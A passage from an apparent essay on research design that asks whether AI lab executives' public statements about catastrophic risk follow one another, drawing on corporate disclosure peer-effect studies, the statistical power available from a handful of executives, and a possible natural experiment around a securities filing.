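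Even if the assumptions hold, six people provide little data. Suppose each executive's estimate also varies from month to month for personal reasons, with a standard deviation of 4 points. The difference between the average of two followers and the average of three others then has a standard error of about 3.7 points, which is larger than the 3-point effect. To have an 80% chance of detecting the effect at the usual level of significance, a researcher would need about 12 separate occasions on which A's estimate moved by 10 points, and few executives change their minds that often in two years.

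Seo (2021), in *Peer effects in corporate disclosure decisions*, found that disclosures by others in the same industry lead a company to disclose more. Most earlier work had assumed that companies decide what to disclose mainly for their own reasons. The effect was stronger for companies facing more strategic uncertainty, and Seo took this as a sign that peers' disclosures reduce a company's uncertainty about its environment. If so, AI labs should influence one another a good deal, since few companies know less about what their industry will look like in two years. But uncertainty could also strengthen reputational herding, because an executive who doesn't know the right answer may find it safest to give the usual one.

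The more convincing disclosure studies use something that affects only some companies. Truong (2023), in *Peer Effects and Disclosure Timing*, used a threshold in the American rules on filing deadlines. Companies just on one side of it have an earlier deadline than similar companies on the other, for reasons unrelated to their news. Truong found that when a peer announced its earnings early, a company brought its own announcement forward. *Institutional ownership, peer pressure and voluntary disclosures* (2017) used the yearly re-sorting of companies between two American share indexes. Companies at the top of the smaller-company index attract many more institutional investors than almost identical companies at the bottom of the larger-company index, and the study used this jump to show that peers affect voluntary disclosure.

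Both designs assume that the rule affects the other companies only through what their peer does. In *Geographic Peer Effects in Management Earnings Forecasts*, Matsumoto, Serfling and Shaikh (2022) found that companies in the same area influence one another's earnings forecasts, partly because they respond to incentives created by the same local investors. Two AI labs that raise money from the same funds could likewise start to sound alike because the funds heard one lab head's warning and began to ask the other about it.

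The nearest equivalent for AI executives would be a rule that silenced one lab head for reasons unrelated to risk. American securities law restricts what a company may say to promote itself while it is preparing to sell shares, and Anthropic filed to sell shares in October 2026. Amodei published his second essay on pacing five weeks after the filing, so the rule did not silence him. If he had stopped talking about catastrophe that October, a researcher could have checked whether his rivals stopped too.
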